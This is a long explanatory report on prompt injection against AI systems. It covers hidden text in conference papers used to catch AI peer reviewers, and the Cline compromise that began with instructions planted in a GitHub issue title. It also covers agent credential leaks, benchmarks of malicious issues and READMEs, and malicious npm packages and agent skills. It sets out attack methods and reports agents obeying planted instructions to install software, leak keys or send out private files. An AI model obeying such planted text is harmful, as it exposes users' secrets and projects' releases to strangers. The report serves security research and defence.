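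ICML's organisers found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, in which 506 referees had used AI after agreeing not to. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 referees who had used AI for more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. Under ICML's rules, each paper must name a referee who reviews other people's work in return, and 398 of the offenders had this role. The organisers first wrote that all 506 had it, and corrected the figure on March 26.

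The penalty was severe because it also affected co-authors who had not reviewed any papers. ICML does warn on its *Peer-review Ethics* page that if a reviewer breaks the rules, all of that person's submissions can be rejected, regardless of merit.

The true number of violations was certainly higher, because the hidden text was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and could catch only people who uploaded the file and pasted in the answer with little editing. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey afterwards in which 22.5% of referees under the strict policy admitted using AI. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 1%, which is a share of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed some help. The survey also suggests that the looser policy was no easier to enforce, since 36.5% of referees under it admitted a use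 that it forbade.

### Complaints at NeurIPS

NeurIPS adopted a similar method later in 2026 to enforce its ban on uploading papers to chatbots. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found hidden instructions when he converted a paper to another format. He assumed the authors were cheating and recommended rejection. He changed his mind only after finding the same thing in a second paper and reading about it on Reddit. The organisers say they have told every referee who asked about the instructions not to penalise the authors, but referees who don't ask could still do so.

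Auer also objects that setting a trap means treating referees as suspects. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing and in the organisers' copy of her own. She thinks using the method amounts to blaming referees for wider problems in peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and shared his method with NeurIPS, says researchers gave it "overwhelming support". Neither his judgement of his own work nor a few complaints on social media is a reliable measure of opinion.

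Some of the NeurIPS phrases, such as "The claims of the paper", are so ordinary that a human referee might easily write them. ICML could calculate its risk of a false accusation because it drew rare pairs at random. NeurIPS has not explained how it decides, saying that details would make the method less effective.

The organisers hold that hidden text is cheating when an author uses it for advantage, but legitimate when a conference uses it to enforce a rule that referees already know. Both conferences had announced their rules, though neither method works as well once people know about the hidden text. A better justification for ICML's version is that its phrases did not influence the verdict. Lin had said that a sincere author would set this kind of neutral trap.

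But conferences that use hidden text to catch referees rely on the same weakness as researchers who use it to get better reviews. ICML's organisers found that most leading models followed their instruction more than 80% of the time, whereas Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 rarely raised a paper's score to 8. Models may follow an instruction to include a harmless phrase more often than one to change their judgement, though the two tests also differed in wording and in how they hid the text. If developers get models to ignore instructions inside documents, conferences will lose this way of catching referees.

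Another conference, AAAI, took a more open approach for its 2026 meeting. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) describes how it gave each of the 22,977 papers sent for full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. In King and Worthington's own experiments, AI reviews rated higher than those of well-paid human experts, so more journals may do the same. An author who hides a note in a paper under such a system can be sure that an AI will receive the paper. But the organisers run the software, so they can first compare the text in each file with what is visible on the page, as Lin recommends.

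## The Cline incident and text planted in issue trackers

A misled AI reviewer can at worst write a bad review, but many software projects now give text from strangers to agents that can also run commands. Almost anyone with an account on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, can open an issue on a public project, and busy projects get more issues than their maintainers can easily handle. Some maintainers therefore have an agent triage new issues, which means reading and labeling each one, looking for duplicates and replying.

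Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent of the same name, added a triage agent to its GitHub project on December 21, 2025. Eight weeks later, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's software. The altered version reached users, and the attack probably began with planted text.

### From an issue title to a publishing credential

The triage agent was Anthropic's Claude, and an automated workflow started it whenever somebody opened an issue. Anthropic's software for such workflows normally responds only to people who have permission to change the project. Cline had turned off that limit and allowed the agent to run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) accepts that this was much the same as letting every GitHub user run commands in the workflow.

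The workflow copied each issue's title straight into the agent's instructions, so a stranger could write a title that began like a bug report and then told the agent to install something. The security researcher Adnan Khan reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that he tried this on his own copy of the project. Claude Opus 4.5 installed his test program in every attempt.

The machine that ran the agent held little worth stealing. It was temporary, the workflow could read Cline's code but not change it, and the only secret directly accessible was the key that Cline used to pay for Claude. The danger came from storage that the triage workflow shared with Cline's other workflows. GitHub lets a project's workflows save files for one another so they don't each have to download the same components every time. One of Cline's other workflows, which built a test version of the software every night, loaded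 components from this shared storage and held the credentials for publishing Cline.

An intruder who could run commands in the triage workflow could leave altered components in the shared storage for the nightly workflow to load, although neither workflow looks especially reckless on its own. Once loaded, the components could copy the publishing credentials available to the nightly workflow.

The credentials for Cline's nightly test versions also worked for its ordinary releases, because Cline published both under the same identity. Khan warned that a thief could have sent malware to the millions of developers who use Cline's extension for code editors, many of whom let it update automatically.

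### What is known about the thief

Khan reported the weakness to Cline on January 1, 2026, and tried to reach the company three more times without getting a useful reply. He published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes.

By then someone else had already used Khan's idea. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from Cline's tracker. A stranger had opened it late on January 27, US Eastern time (January 28 UTC). The issue's title contained instructions to the triage agent that closely followed Khan's. The stranger's account name imitated the one GitHub uses for its own automation. Within about five minutes, the stranger had closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". Khan's test copy had been public, and Bargury concludes that the stranger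 found the method there.

Khan noticed that Cline's nightly workflow failed several times between January 31 and February 3. The failures had an unusual feature that matched a tool he had published for tampering with shared storage. On February 10 he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for two of the registries where Cline publishes. He forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its credentials. But Cline had deleted the wrong npm token on February 9 and left the exposed one active, relying on a management page that wrongly showed no active tokens. Someone used the exposed token on February 17.

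| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger planted instructions in an issue title on January 27 | Archived record of the issue | Established |
| Cline's agent obeyed them | Similar titles worked on Khan's copy | Inferred |
| An intruder tampered with the shared storage | Failed nightly runs with a known telltale sign | Likely |
| The intruder copied the npm token from the nightly workflow | The anonymous email and the later misuse of the token | Inferred |
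| Someone used the token to publish an altered package on February 17 | Cline's investigation and advisory | Established |
| One person did all of this | Timing and similar methods | Inferred |

Cline explains what an attacker could have done but doesn't say how the thief actually got the token. Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in but also says the starting point is unclear. Bargury, by contrast, states with high confidence that the owner of the imitation account stole the credentials and published the package. His evidence for the planted title is strong, but he could not recover the scripts the account used, and he has no direct evidence connecting the account to the publication three weeks later. He also found three accounts probing a test project at another company, New Relic, during the same week, so more than one person could plausibly have found Cline's weakness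 too.

Bargury thinks the thief was a bug bounty hunter, someone who finds security flaws for rewards, and meant the altered package as a demonstration. This guess is reasonable because the imitation account had also probed the New Relic project, which invited such testing, and the package did little harm. But bounty programs don't usually allow people to publish software to a company's customers.

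### Four thousand downloads

The altered package contained the same main program as Cline's previous release, with one addition that caused npm to install OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, on the same machine. The security company StepSecurity detected the suspicious release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline published a clean version almost eight hours after the altered one. Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected.

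Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* gave the incident its best-known headline. The headline is wrong because about 4,000 is the number of downloads, not developer machines. Build servers, mirrors and security scanners also download packages, and one developer may download the same package several times. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline's command-line program had around 90,000 downloads a week, which works out at roughly 4,300 in eight hours, so 4,000 is about what ordinary traffic would produce. Nobody has published a count of the machines behind those downloads.

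"Compromised" is also too strong. People who installed the package got OpenClaw, an AI agent they hadn't asked for, which is fairly serious. But Cline found no malicious code and no stolen user data, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the thief controlled the copies of OpenClaw.

The official advisory, OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the severity as low. Bargury objects that the rating should be as high as possible. The low rating fits the harm that users suffered, while Bargury is considering that the thief could have used the same token to publish malware.

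Most of the known burden fell on Cline. The company checked every release from the previous eight weeks across four distribution channels, replaced its credentials and began working with outside security firms. It also stopped using AI triage and switched to a publishing method that doesn't need a long-lived token.

### Demonstrations against other projects

Daelman, of the security company Aikido, had already described the pattern behind Cline's mistake in *PromptPwnd*, published in December 2025, the same month that Cline added its agent. In this pattern, a workflow gives strangers' text to an agent that has secrets and powerful tools. His main example was Google's project for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. On a private copy of the project with test credentials, a planted instruction made the triage agent write its access keys into the text of the issue. In the public project,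 anyone could have read them. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

Aikido says at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the same pattern, but it doesn't name them and had confirmed an exploit for only some of the workflows it found. It calls its work a "real-world demonstration". The vulnerable workflow was real, but the test used no real credentials, and Aikido reports no victims.

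In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan published "Comment and Control", an attack he developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how it worked on agents from three companies. Anthropic's security reviewer, which looks for flaws in proposed code, followed instructions in the title of a pull request and revealed credentials. In one version, it listed them as a security finding. Google's agent revealed a full API key. GitHub's Copilot agent followed instructions in a hidden comment despite three extra layers of protection, but only after a person had assigned the issue to it.

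All three companies confirmed the findings and paid small rewards. Anthropic paid the least, $100, although it had rated the problem critical. It blocked one tool that the attack had used, but Guan says the method still works in principle. Google added more warnings to its agent's standing instructions but left the agent with the same tools. GitHub classified the problem as a known limitation of the design. SecurityWeek mentions no victims.

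GitLost, a vulnerability that the security company Noma disclosed in July 2026, exposed code instead of credentials. It affected Agentic Workflows, a GitHub feature that lets a project describe an agent's job in ordinary language. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) explains that an outsider could get data from a company's private code by posting one issue on a public project. Noma's researchers wrote an issue that looked like a routine request, and the agent publicly replied with the contents of a private repository.

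Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to how the workflow was set up, whereas The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports Noma's view that no change to the code can fix the flaw. These explanations are compatible, because somebody had to give one agent both access to private code and a way to post in public, and a software patch can't easily make that combination safe while the agent also reads strangers' requests.

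Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had got much the same result in May 2025 with a different GitHub tool. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* uses their attack to illustrate what he calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has private data, reads hostile instructions and can send information out. Checking for these three conditions is a useful test for a single agent, and Noma's target clearly failed it. Cline's agent is a harder case because it had almost no private data of its own, so someone checking that agent alone could have missed the credentials in the nightly workflow.

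### Forty-three real attempts

These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how many people try them. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for instructions in text that agents receive but GitHub hides from people. They found 43 attacks from October 2025 to September 2026, about one per 3.3 million items.

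The true number is higher. The researchers had every new issue and pull request from June to September 2026, but only partial records for earlier months and for comments. They also excluded visible instructions, so the count omits the best-known attack of this kind, in which the text was planted in a title on Cline's tracker.

| Aim | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the agent's secrets | 19 | A bug report told Google's duplicate-finding agent to put an access token where a later step might reveal it |
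| Use the agent for a side job | 16 | Issues told any agent working on them to follow an account and promote its projects |
| Forge the agent's decision | 8 | A note told Microsoft's triage agent that somebody had already reviewed and approved the issue |

One account posted eleven of the side-job issues in its own repositories on a single day, so the 43 attacks represent at most 33 separate efforts. Many of the others took some preparation. The planted text in 24 attacks addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and in nine it named that agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's workflow. Nineteen attacks targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Attackers targeted Gemini CLI, which Daelman had tested, four times between March and August 2026.

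Twelve of the attacks date from August and September 2026, and nine of those targeted the same group of large companies. Seven of the twelve tried to steal secrets, and four tried to forge a decision. There is no sign of a steady increase, with 15 attacks in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. The eleven issues from one account make up most of the June total.

Nakibly and Babo did not establish whether any of the 43 succeeded, and some may have been unauthorised research. Six would have sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works. Most of the accounts were well established, with a median age of 2.8 years. The researchers excluded harmless tests that were labelled as tests, but counted those that could have received real secrets. That seems fair, since a project's maintainers can't know what a stranger will do with a stolen key.

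To see whether the attacks might work, the researchers replayed all 43 on five recent models with simulated tools. Four models never carried out a planted instruction. The fifth, the small and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, fully or partly carried out eight (19%). It followed half of the attempts to forge a decision, but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. A project that has to process every new issue is likely to choose a small, cheap model, so Luna's result may be the most relevant.

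In some of the trials counted as resistance, the model gave no answer at all, so the genuine bug report got no response either. This happened in 22 of the 43 trials for Claude Opus 5.5 and in 16 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model also had only one try at each attack and could take only one step, so the rates for real agents may differ.

### Hidden notes between a project's own agents

None of the models followed an attack once the researchers had removed the hidden comments. A project could also remove them before passing an issue to its agent. This would not have protected Cline, because its agent read the instructions in a visible title. Removing hidden comments would also break a practice that has become much more common than attacks.

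Nakibly and Babo confirmed 2,281 pieces of hidden text for AI systems, of which 1,519 were messages from projects to their own agents. For example, an agent may leave a hidden note on an issue to say that it has started work, so that other agents skip the issue. Between June and September 2026, the rate of such messages in new issues and pull requests rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million.

Anyone who can comment on an issue can type the same kind of note. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 notes that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check, and an attacker could benefit from forging one. The researchers saw no attack that copied a project's real notes, and they did not test whether the agents check who wrote a note before acting on it. They recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what the project's members and software write.

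The hidden text was also difficult to classify automatically. The researchers' AI classifier labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but human reviewers confirmed only 32 of them. Reviewers found the other 11 attacks among items the classifier had put in a less serious category. Many of the false alarms were a project's firmly worded orders to its own agents, which are hard to distinguish from attacks without knowing who is entitled to give them.

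### When the issue is the task

A triage agent has no good reason to install software because an issue asks for it. A coding agent that has to fix the issue faces a harder decision, because it is supposed to do what the issue requests. One of the 43 attacks exploited this on a small bot for the chat service Discord. The bot's owner had a coding agent build features that users suggested, and one user requested a new command, adding hidden text that said the command should secretly award them a million points. The agent would have needed to judge whether the owner wanted this feature, not just recognise the text as an instruction.

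*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested how well coding agents make such judgements. It turned six genuine issues from two Python projects, SymPy and requests, into 696 malicious versions. The planted request might be in the issue itself, a comment on it, a PDF, a website, the project's code or the description of an image. Every version was given to six combinations of agent and model, for a total of 4,176 laboratory runs. The agents carried out the harmful request in 2,776 runs (66.5%).

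Attacks succeeded far more often when the request looked ordinary. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a success rate of 96.6% for installing a rigged package, which looks to an agent like a normal part of fixing code. The rate was 84.7% for changing the agent's own settings to turn off safety prompts, 59.8% for leaving a hidden script to run later and 24.9% for overloading the computer. Hiding the text, translating it into Mandarin or moving it made hardly any difference, except that text planted in an image description succeeded in only 16.7% of runs, compared with 72.2% for the other locations.

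The model mattered much more than the agent software around it, as figures from Hyrax's *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026) and Vaughan show.

| Agent | With GPT-5.3 Codex | With GPT-5.4 | With Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Desktop | 84.8% | 73.6% | Not tested | 79.2% |
| Cursor | 84.8% | 73.6% | 41.1% | 66.5% |
| Claude Code | Not tested | Not tested | 41.1% | 41.1% |

The figure for Cursor with GPT-5.4 can be calculated from Cursor's average. Cursor was more than twice as likely to obey with GPT-5.3 Codex as with Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet each model obeyed at the same rate in both agents that used it. Separate runs of a language model seldom agree this exactly, so the published rates may be pooled across agents for each model. If so, they can't show small differences between the agents. But Singh and colleagues also examined what stopped the failed attacks, and found that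 almost all the refusals came from the models.

The 66.5% is not an estimate of how often malicious issues succeed on GitHub. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* reports that all the variants came from six issues in two projects and that the researchers used only one wording for the developer's request. A weakness in one original issue could therefore appear in more than a hundred variants. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

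Real attacks succeeded far less often in Nakibly and Babo's replay, where five newer models obeyed in only 8 of 215 trials. The newer models may be better at refusing, but the requests were also very different. Many of the real attackers openly asked for secrets or claimed a false authority, which a model can learn to recognise. The benchmark's most successful request was for a package that the work seemed to need. Real attacks may succeed more often if attackers learn to write requests more like those in the benchmark.

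Hyrax, which sells code-review software, argues that checking the agent's finished work would catch all four kinds of attack before a project accepted the code. A check might catch a hidden script or a changed setting, but it would come too late to stop a malicious package, which can run code as soon as the agent installs it.

Vaughan prefers to limit what the agent can do. He points to Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, which by default can't connect to the internet while it works, so it can't download a rigged package even if the model tries to install one. The benchmark didn't include Codex CLI, and Vaughan says no independent test has confirmed how well its limits stop these attacks. The limits also get in the way of ordinary work, because many bug fixes need a new package. If a team lets its agent download packages without asking a person first, it is again relying on the model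 to reject rigged ones.

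## Documentation, package metadata and add-on registries read by coding agents

A coding agent often learns which packages to install from the project's own documentation. Most projects have a README, a page that explains what the software does and how to set it up. When a user asks an agent to install a project, the agent's task is to follow the README. Because READMEs contain many commands to run, an instruction to run one looks less odd there than in a bug report.

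Many projects also keep a file of instructions for agents, usually named AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or copilot-instructions.md. According to *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot load such a file at the start of a session as background for their work. The user doesn't have to mention the file or even know it exists.

### What the instruction files contain

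Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 projects and sorted the contents of 332 that developers had written for Claude Code. Three quarters had instructions for running the project's tests, 70% gave details such as coding style, and 62% included commands for building and running the software. Only 14.5% mentioned security. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2026) found at least one such file in 466 (5%) of 10,000 popular, mature projects, so the practice was still fairly new. Many of the rules they read were direct orders or prohibitions.

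A planted line would be hard to spot in such a file. Most of the files already contain commands, and the typical Claude Code file is about as hard to read as a legal document. Two thirds of the Claude Code files had changed more than once, usually by a small addition. One project's file includes an instruction for agents to update it whenever they learn something useful, so an agent misled by planted text elsewhere might copy that text into the file, where the next agent would read it.

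Neither study looked for attacks. Nakibly and Babo cite earlier experiments with rule files, which serve the same purpose in AI code editors. In those experiments, altered rule files took over the editor in up to 84% of attempts.

### Hidden text in two million READMEs

Nakibly and Babo also checked the READMEs of GitHub's two million most-starred projects for hidden text aimed at AI systems and found it in 107. In 80 of these, the text steered what agents read or wrote, for example by sending them to the project's documentation. In 23, it restricted what agents could do. Only four contained attacks, and these used just two different texts, each found in a project and a renamed copy of it.

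In one case, a project's own lead developer added an encoded instruction for any language model to buy a token called BETA. In another, an instruction told coding agents to download, launch and train a model from start to finish without asking the user for confirmation. Its author may only have wanted to save users some clicks, but Nakibly and Babo count it as an attack because it removes a check that protects the user.

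A rate of four in two million suggests that hidden text is rare in popular projects. But the search would have missed a false setup step in plain view, and an attacker has little reason to hide a step that looks like all the others.

### ReadSecBench

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of visible step in the laboratory. They collected 500 real READMEs, 100 for each of five programming languages, and added an instruction to the setup or requirements section that would send a private file to an outside server. They call the collection ReadSecBench. In the main tests, they used Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from February 2025, and counted an attack as successful only if the private data left the machine.

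Direct commands succeeded about 84% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*. Suggestions succeeded less often because the agent sometimes skipped them as optional. An instruction could also be on a page linked from the README. The success rate was highest, at about 91%, when the instruction was two links away from the README. In a smaller experiment, Kao and colleagues varied the distance and the kind of request, with seven attempts for each combination.

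| Planted request | In the README | 1 link away | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a file to a server by command | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Upload a file through an application | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Email a file to someone | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

The agent was much more careful about email than about the other two methods, although all three would have exposed the same file. Kao and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat messages to people, but not ordinary file operations, as risky. They also propose letting agents follow only one level of links. This would do little against the attacks in the table, because those that didn't use email nearly always worked from the README or from one link away.

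Fifteen people at a European university each read three of the altered READMEs, and none identified a planted instruction. In 3 of the 45 reviews, the reader vaguely sensed that something was inappropriate. But the researchers had asked for comments on clarity without mentioning security, so the result applies to ordinary reading, and someone checking a README for attacks might do better.

AI detectors had mixed results. When asked simply whether a README was safe, GPT-4o flagged 90% of the altered files and none of the originals. It flagged only 30% of the files whose planted instruction was on a linked page. All the published detection rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests a very small sample.

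### Newer models

Kao and colleagues also ran four other models in a simulation, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Between 46% and 79% of attempts led the model to call a function that would have leaked data. All the models in the attack tests date from 2025 or earlier.

They also tried three other agents, which attempted to carry out the instructions but failed. One of them, OpenDevin, found the right file and issued the right command, but its sandbox blocked outgoing connections. The paper calls this a capability gap rather than a security success. The user's file is safe either way, and blocking connections is the kind of limit Vaughan recommends for coding agents.

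Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of newer models in *Beyond the Payload*. They put code that steals a secret into the configuration or test files of 20 real projects, then gave OpenAI's Codex agent, with GPT-5.4, ordinary jobs in 1,920 laboratory runs. The theft succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the agent was asked to run the tests, 24.9% when asked to set up the project, 14.8% when asked to add a feature and 8.6% when asked to fix a bug. An agent may run tests without ever looking inside them, whereas it has to read and choose code carefully to fix a bug.

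Among the agents compared, the attack succeeded most often against Codex, with both GPT-5.4 and the newer GPT-5.5, and less often against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding security rules to Codex's instructions made it warn the user more often but did not clearly reduce thefts, often because the warning came after the code had run.

The setup figure of 24.9% is far below ReadSecBench's 84%, but this doesn't show that newer models are safer with READMEs, because Zhu and colleagues hid code in files that an agent may run without reading. A step in a README works only if the model reads it and decides to follow it.

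### An npm package that addressed AI scanners

Some security companies now use language models to check packages for malware, which gives attackers another AI reader to influence. In late 2025 the security company Koi reported an npm package containing a line with an instruction to the reader to forget what it knew and a claim that the code was legitimate and tested. The program never used the line, so the only plausible reason to include it was to sway an AI system reading the code.

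The package, eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, imitated a popular add-on for ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, but had none of the add-on's functions. Installing it ran code that sent any passwords and keys in the computer's environment settings to an outside address. This was a real attack, although nobody has published a count of victims. Koi reported nearly 17,000 downloads and The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988, but as with the altered Cline package, these aren't counts of affected machines.

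Koi's own scanner, which looks for attempts to manipulate AI tools, flagged the package because of the line. Koi doesn't know whether the line misled any other scanner. Few honest packages would contain such a line, apart from those that test or study scanners, so a thief who adds one risks drawing attention to the theft.

An automated check flagged version 1.1.6 of the package, and OSV's public record of the malware, *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), dates from February 20, 2024. The package survived for so long because the attacker kept publishing new versions. According to Koi, no vulnerability database flagged these versions, and npm had removed none of them by the time of Koi's report.

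### Skills

A skill is an add-on that prepares an agent for a task such as summarising videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. It contains a file of instructions and often some scripts. Text addressed to an AI system is unusual in an npm package, but a skill consists mainly of such text. (Agents also read descriptions of the tools that users connect to them, which raise a similar problem.) The Hacker News (2026) describes ClawHub as a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline package installed.

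A skill gets all the permissions of the agent that uses it. According to the security company Snyk (2026), these can include running commands, changing files, reading stored passwords and sending messages. In early February 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only an instruction file and a week-old GitHub account, and there was no security review. The number of new skills published each day had risen from fewer than 50 in mid-January to more than 500.

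Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, with the help of an OpenClaw agent, and found that 341 were malicious. Of these, 335 came from what looks like a single campaign. Their documentation appeared professional, but it included instructions to install a helper program as a prerequisite. The program was malware that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private data. Some of the instructions involved opening a web page and pasting text from it into a terminal, which a person might do as readily as an agent, so the campaign targeted people as well as AI readers. Koi does not report how many people or agents installed the malware.

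The other six skills used different methods. Two hid a backdoor to the user's computer in working code for searching a betting market, and one was disguised as a weather tool but sent the agent's stored keys to an outside address.

By February 16, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among the more than 10,700 on ClawHub. The count had more than doubled in about two weeks, but the malicious share had fallen from 12% to under 8% because the registry had grown even faster. Neither figure is a good measure of how many attackers there were, since one campaign published hundreds of near-copies with random letters at the end of their names.

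### From 0.3% to 42%

Other counts from 2026 vary widely. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub, and human reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious. *Context Matters* (2026) reports what OpenClaw's scanner flagged as suspicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) gives the registry's verdicts on a later, much larger collection.

| Source | Skills | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
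| Koi, early February | 2,857 | Malicious, confirmed by a researcher | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk, February | 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by people | 76 (1.9%) |
| Snyk, February | 3,984 | At least one critical problem | 534 (13.4%) |
| Snyk, February | 3,984 | Any security flaw | 1,467 (36.8%) |
| *Context Matters*, March | 14,244 | Flagged by OpenClaw's scanner | 5,973 (41.9%) |
| *ClawHub Security Signals*, June | 67,453 | Malicious in the registry's verdict | 206 (0.3%) |
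| *ClawHub Security Signals*, June | 67,453 | Suspicious in the registry's verdict | 25,504 (37.8%) |

Unit 42 also cites the security company Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks were malicious.

Koi and Snyk looked at much the same marketplace within days of each other, but Koi counted more than four times as many malicious skills. Snyk says its 76 come from a small sample and undercount the true total. Its 13.4% for critical problems is much closer to Koi's figure. The collection behind June's 0.3% holds only skills that were public at the time and probably leaves out those ClawHub had already removed, so the figure doesn't show that ClawHub had become forty times safer. *ClawHub Security Signals* studies how scanners disagree and doesn't claim to estimate how common malicious skills are.

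The highest figures mostly measure risk. Snyk's 36.8% includes skills that fetch web pages, because those pages might contain planted instructions, but many skills are meant to fetch web pages. Snyk's table puts prompt injection at 2.6% of ClawHub skills, or roughly 100. Its headline reported prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads, but both numbers count skills with any flaw.

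*SoK* (2026), an academic survey of research on skills, has since repeated the mistake. It calls the 36.8% a "malicious-skill rate", though that figure is about 19 times the share that Snyk confirmed as malicious. The 36.8% may be too high even as the share of skills with any kind of flaw. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Snyk's more technical account by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, puts the share of ClawHub skills with passwords or keys written into them at 0.7%, compared with 10.9% in the first article. It still gives the total as 1,467 flawed skills, although a change that large would probably lower it.

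### Prompt injection in a file of instructions

An assistant reading Saxton's page about bin collections could reasonably distrust any instruction on it, since the page was only supposed to supply information. But users install skills for their instructions, and a legitimate skill may tell the agent to run a script, download a program or use a password.

Snyk therefore counts only hidden or deceptive instructions that go beyond the skill's stated purpose. This definition is sensible, but a scanner that applies it has to determine each skill's purpose and which instructions serve it. A backup skill normally sends files to an outside server, but a weather skill that does so is stealing them. Even the false prerequisites that Koi found look legitimate until someone examines the program they install. Of the 76 skills Snyk confirmed as malicious, all contained malicious code and 91% contained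 prompt injection by this definition.

*MalSkillBench* (2026), a test collection of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, likewise concludes that a detector must consider a skill's task, code and instructions together. Existing scanners tend to specialize. In the June data from ClawHub, 81.9% of the flagged skills had a warning from only one of the three scanners. VirusTotal, which checks files for known malware, flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills. Nvidia's SkillSpector, which looks for risky behavior by agents, flagged only 14 of them but three quarters of the suspicious skills. *SkillSecurer* (2026) therefore treats scanner reports on 954 popular skills as "complementary security signals rather than a common ground-truth label". Adding up the scanners' warnings would not show how many skills are dangerous.

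A skill can also change after a scanner has approved it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a site for AI agents, that downloads a new copy of its own instructions every few hours. They don't accuse the operator of misusing this, but whoever controls the server could give new orders to every agent that has the skill. About 2.9% of ClawHub skills depend on outside code or instructions that someone could change in this way.

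Removing a malicious skill may not be enough. Snyk advises users to check their agents' memory files too, where the skill could have left instructions for later sessions, though it doesn't name a skill that has done so.

### Who can write there

Almost anyone can post in a project's issue tracker, but an outsider who wants to plant text in a README or AGENTS.md has to get a maintainer to accept a pull request, steal a maintainer's account or publish their own project. This probably helps explain why 39 of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found outside READMEs were in issues. ClawHub was much more open to newcomers, but they could publish only their own skills, and users had to choose to install them.

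The people at risk also differ, because text in an issue mainly reaches the project's own agents, whereas a README reaches the agents of everyone who tries the software. A careful maintainer can protect those users from outsiders, but nobody protects them from a dishonest owner. Popularity is a poor guide to safety, because Zhu and colleagues point out that owners can buy fake stars, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw malicious skills with high download counts.

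Coding agents look for instructions in these places, so they may follow any that an attacker manages to plant there. Kao and colleagues recommend giving a downloaded project's documentation less authority than the user's request, and checking an instruction more strictly if it involves sending files or running commands. Installation rarely requires sending a private file, so an agent could ask the user before sending one without much inconvenience. Running commands is harder to restrict, because an agent that ignores every command in a README can't install the software.

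## What happens to open-source maintainers

Maintainers write many of the files that coding agents follow, and some now use those files to deal with uninvited agents. The best-known example is awesome-mcp-servers, a popular GitHub list of programs that connect AI models to outside tools and data. Its maintainer, known as punkpeye, had reviewed and closed over 2,000 pull requests by hand in twelve months. Early in 2026, new pull requests rose from a handful a day to 20, 50 or more, and their descriptions began to sound as if they came from a template.

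Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026), the maintainer's own account, describes what happened after someone on Discord jokingly suggested prompt injection. The maintainer added a note to the project's contribution guide that promised automated agents faster merging if they put three robot emoji at the end of a pull request's title. In the first 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emoji. The maintainer guessed that another 8 were also automated, which would make 29 of 40, or just over 70%. (A summary that circulated with the post gives 40%, but the post's own numbers come to just over half.)

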